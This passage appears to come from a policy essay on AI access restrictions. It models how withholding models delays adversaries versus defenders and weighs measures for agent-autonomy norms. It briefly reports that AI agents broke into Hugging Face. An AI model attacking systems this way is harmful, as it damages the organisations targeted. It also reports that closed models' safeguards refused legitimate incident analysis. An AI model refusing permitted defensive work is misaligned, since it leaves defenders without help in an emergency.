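Restrictions delay only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a model on this observation and distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and from the many small, scattered defenders of computer systems. Sophisticated adversaries can steal an AI model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Small defenders often can't do any of these.

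In the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute while access is restricted. Adversaries find one at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. The main condition is simple: restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when

λ_S > λ_D.

At time t, the share of a group that still has no substitute, and that immediate release would therefore have helped, is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative values of λ are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release would have made a difference to 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. It would also have helped nearly all the opportunists, because they hardly look for substitutes, so the condition alone doesn't prove that release is better.

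Commey also calculates when staged access gives defenders a real head start. If selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ, and the model becomes public after a time τ, the chance that they finish before both the release and the adversaries is

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With Commey's μ of 2.5 a year and a one-year period of restricted access, P is 70%. If adversaries found a substitute in five months on average, matching the open-weight lag, P would fall to 51%. A long restriction achieves little when defenders are slow to use it.

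The rates are assumptions, and which policy comes out best depends heavily on them. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards was best in 44%, staged access in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey widened the input ranges, the share for permanent control rose to 32%. The model is better for finding what an argument depends on than for choosing a policy.

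After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. This delayed the staff during an emergency, and they finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines.

The condition means something different for the approval norm. The people who can switch to substitutes fastest are those who most want an agent that never asks for approval, and they already have OpenClaw and a downloaded model. A restriction barely affects them and mostly delays ordinary companies, which counts against the restriction in Commey's model. But whether a norm becomes established depends largely on what ordinary companies expect and buy, so delaying them lengthens the window even though determined users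 get around the restriction. The drawback is that these companies lose cheaper and more private models that they might have used with every approval step in place.

The sign-off norm gets no such benefit, because the rivals that matter there are well-funded laboratories. They can find substitutes for restricted products faster than almost anyone, so the restrictions affect them last.

### The case against a longer window

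A longer window lets a few companies decide for longer what the best agents may do, and a company that asks the government for one is also asking for protection from its competitors. The industry letter argues that relying on a small number of closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Commey argues that a laboratory that restricts access keeps its subscription revenue, its customers' dependence and their usage data whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may favour more restriction than society should want.

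Outside scrutiny would also suffer if regulators pushed open models further behind the frontier. Researchers can examine and modify an open model, and its developer can't cut off their access. With open models further behind, independent researchers would study less important systems and know less about how the newest agents behave without supervision.

The most serious objection for supporters of an autonomy norm is that the leaders may not deserve the extra time. Mistral's default is already stricter than Anthropic's, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. If followers have better norms than the leaders, helping the leaders stay ahead would make those norms less likely to spread.

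The reply that open weights reduce the concentration of power is only partly convincing. Open weights lower prices and let customers change suppliers, but they do less to spread power over future models, because training a frontier model still takes many chips. However, a customer who can leave has some power over a supplier, and bans on open weights would permanently remove that power to lengthen the window by about three months.

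On scrutiny, the leaders can answer that auditors inside a laboratory could find out who approved a training run, which nobody can learn from the weights. This is a sound point about the sign-off norm, provided the auditors get access. For other research, Amodei doubts that openness favours defenders in every field. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop.

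Aiming the measures at conduct would better answer the objection about norms. A rule that customer agents must ask by default before paying or emailing outsiders would require no change from Mistral but would oblige Anthropic to change Claude Code. Hosting duties could work the same way, with lighter obligations for business customers who can show that their agents ask. Restrictions based on nationality or openness would hold back even a careful follower and spare a careless leader, because they don't depend on how a developer's agents behave.

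Even the useful measures help little compared with wider participation. Lengthening the window by two months raises the approval norm's chance of settling in time from 31% to 36%, whereas persuading Meta to join would raise it from 10% to 31%.

The table gives rough estimates of how many months each measure adds, most of them judgements. The estimates for the pace norm refer to the catch-up time, and those for chips and distillation apply only to Chinese followers.

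| Measure | Approval norm | Sign-off norm | Pace norm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4–7 | Lost chip sales, faster growth of China's own industry |
| Halving distillation | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | Identity checks and less flexible products |
| Holding new models back for three months | None, unless leaders use the time to settle the norm | 3 | At least 3 | Customers wait or switch to rivals |
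| Testing open and closed models alike | 0–3, by removing a handicap | None, unless tests come before internal use | None, but the norm settles sooner | Delay and expense for open developers |
| Duties on hosting firms | 1–3 for large American companies | None | None | Higher prices for start-ups |
| Safeguards that are harder to remove | About 0 | None | None | Research effort, some loss of flexibility |
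| Ban on Chinese weights | About 3 for large American companies | None | None | Less competition, possible retaliation |
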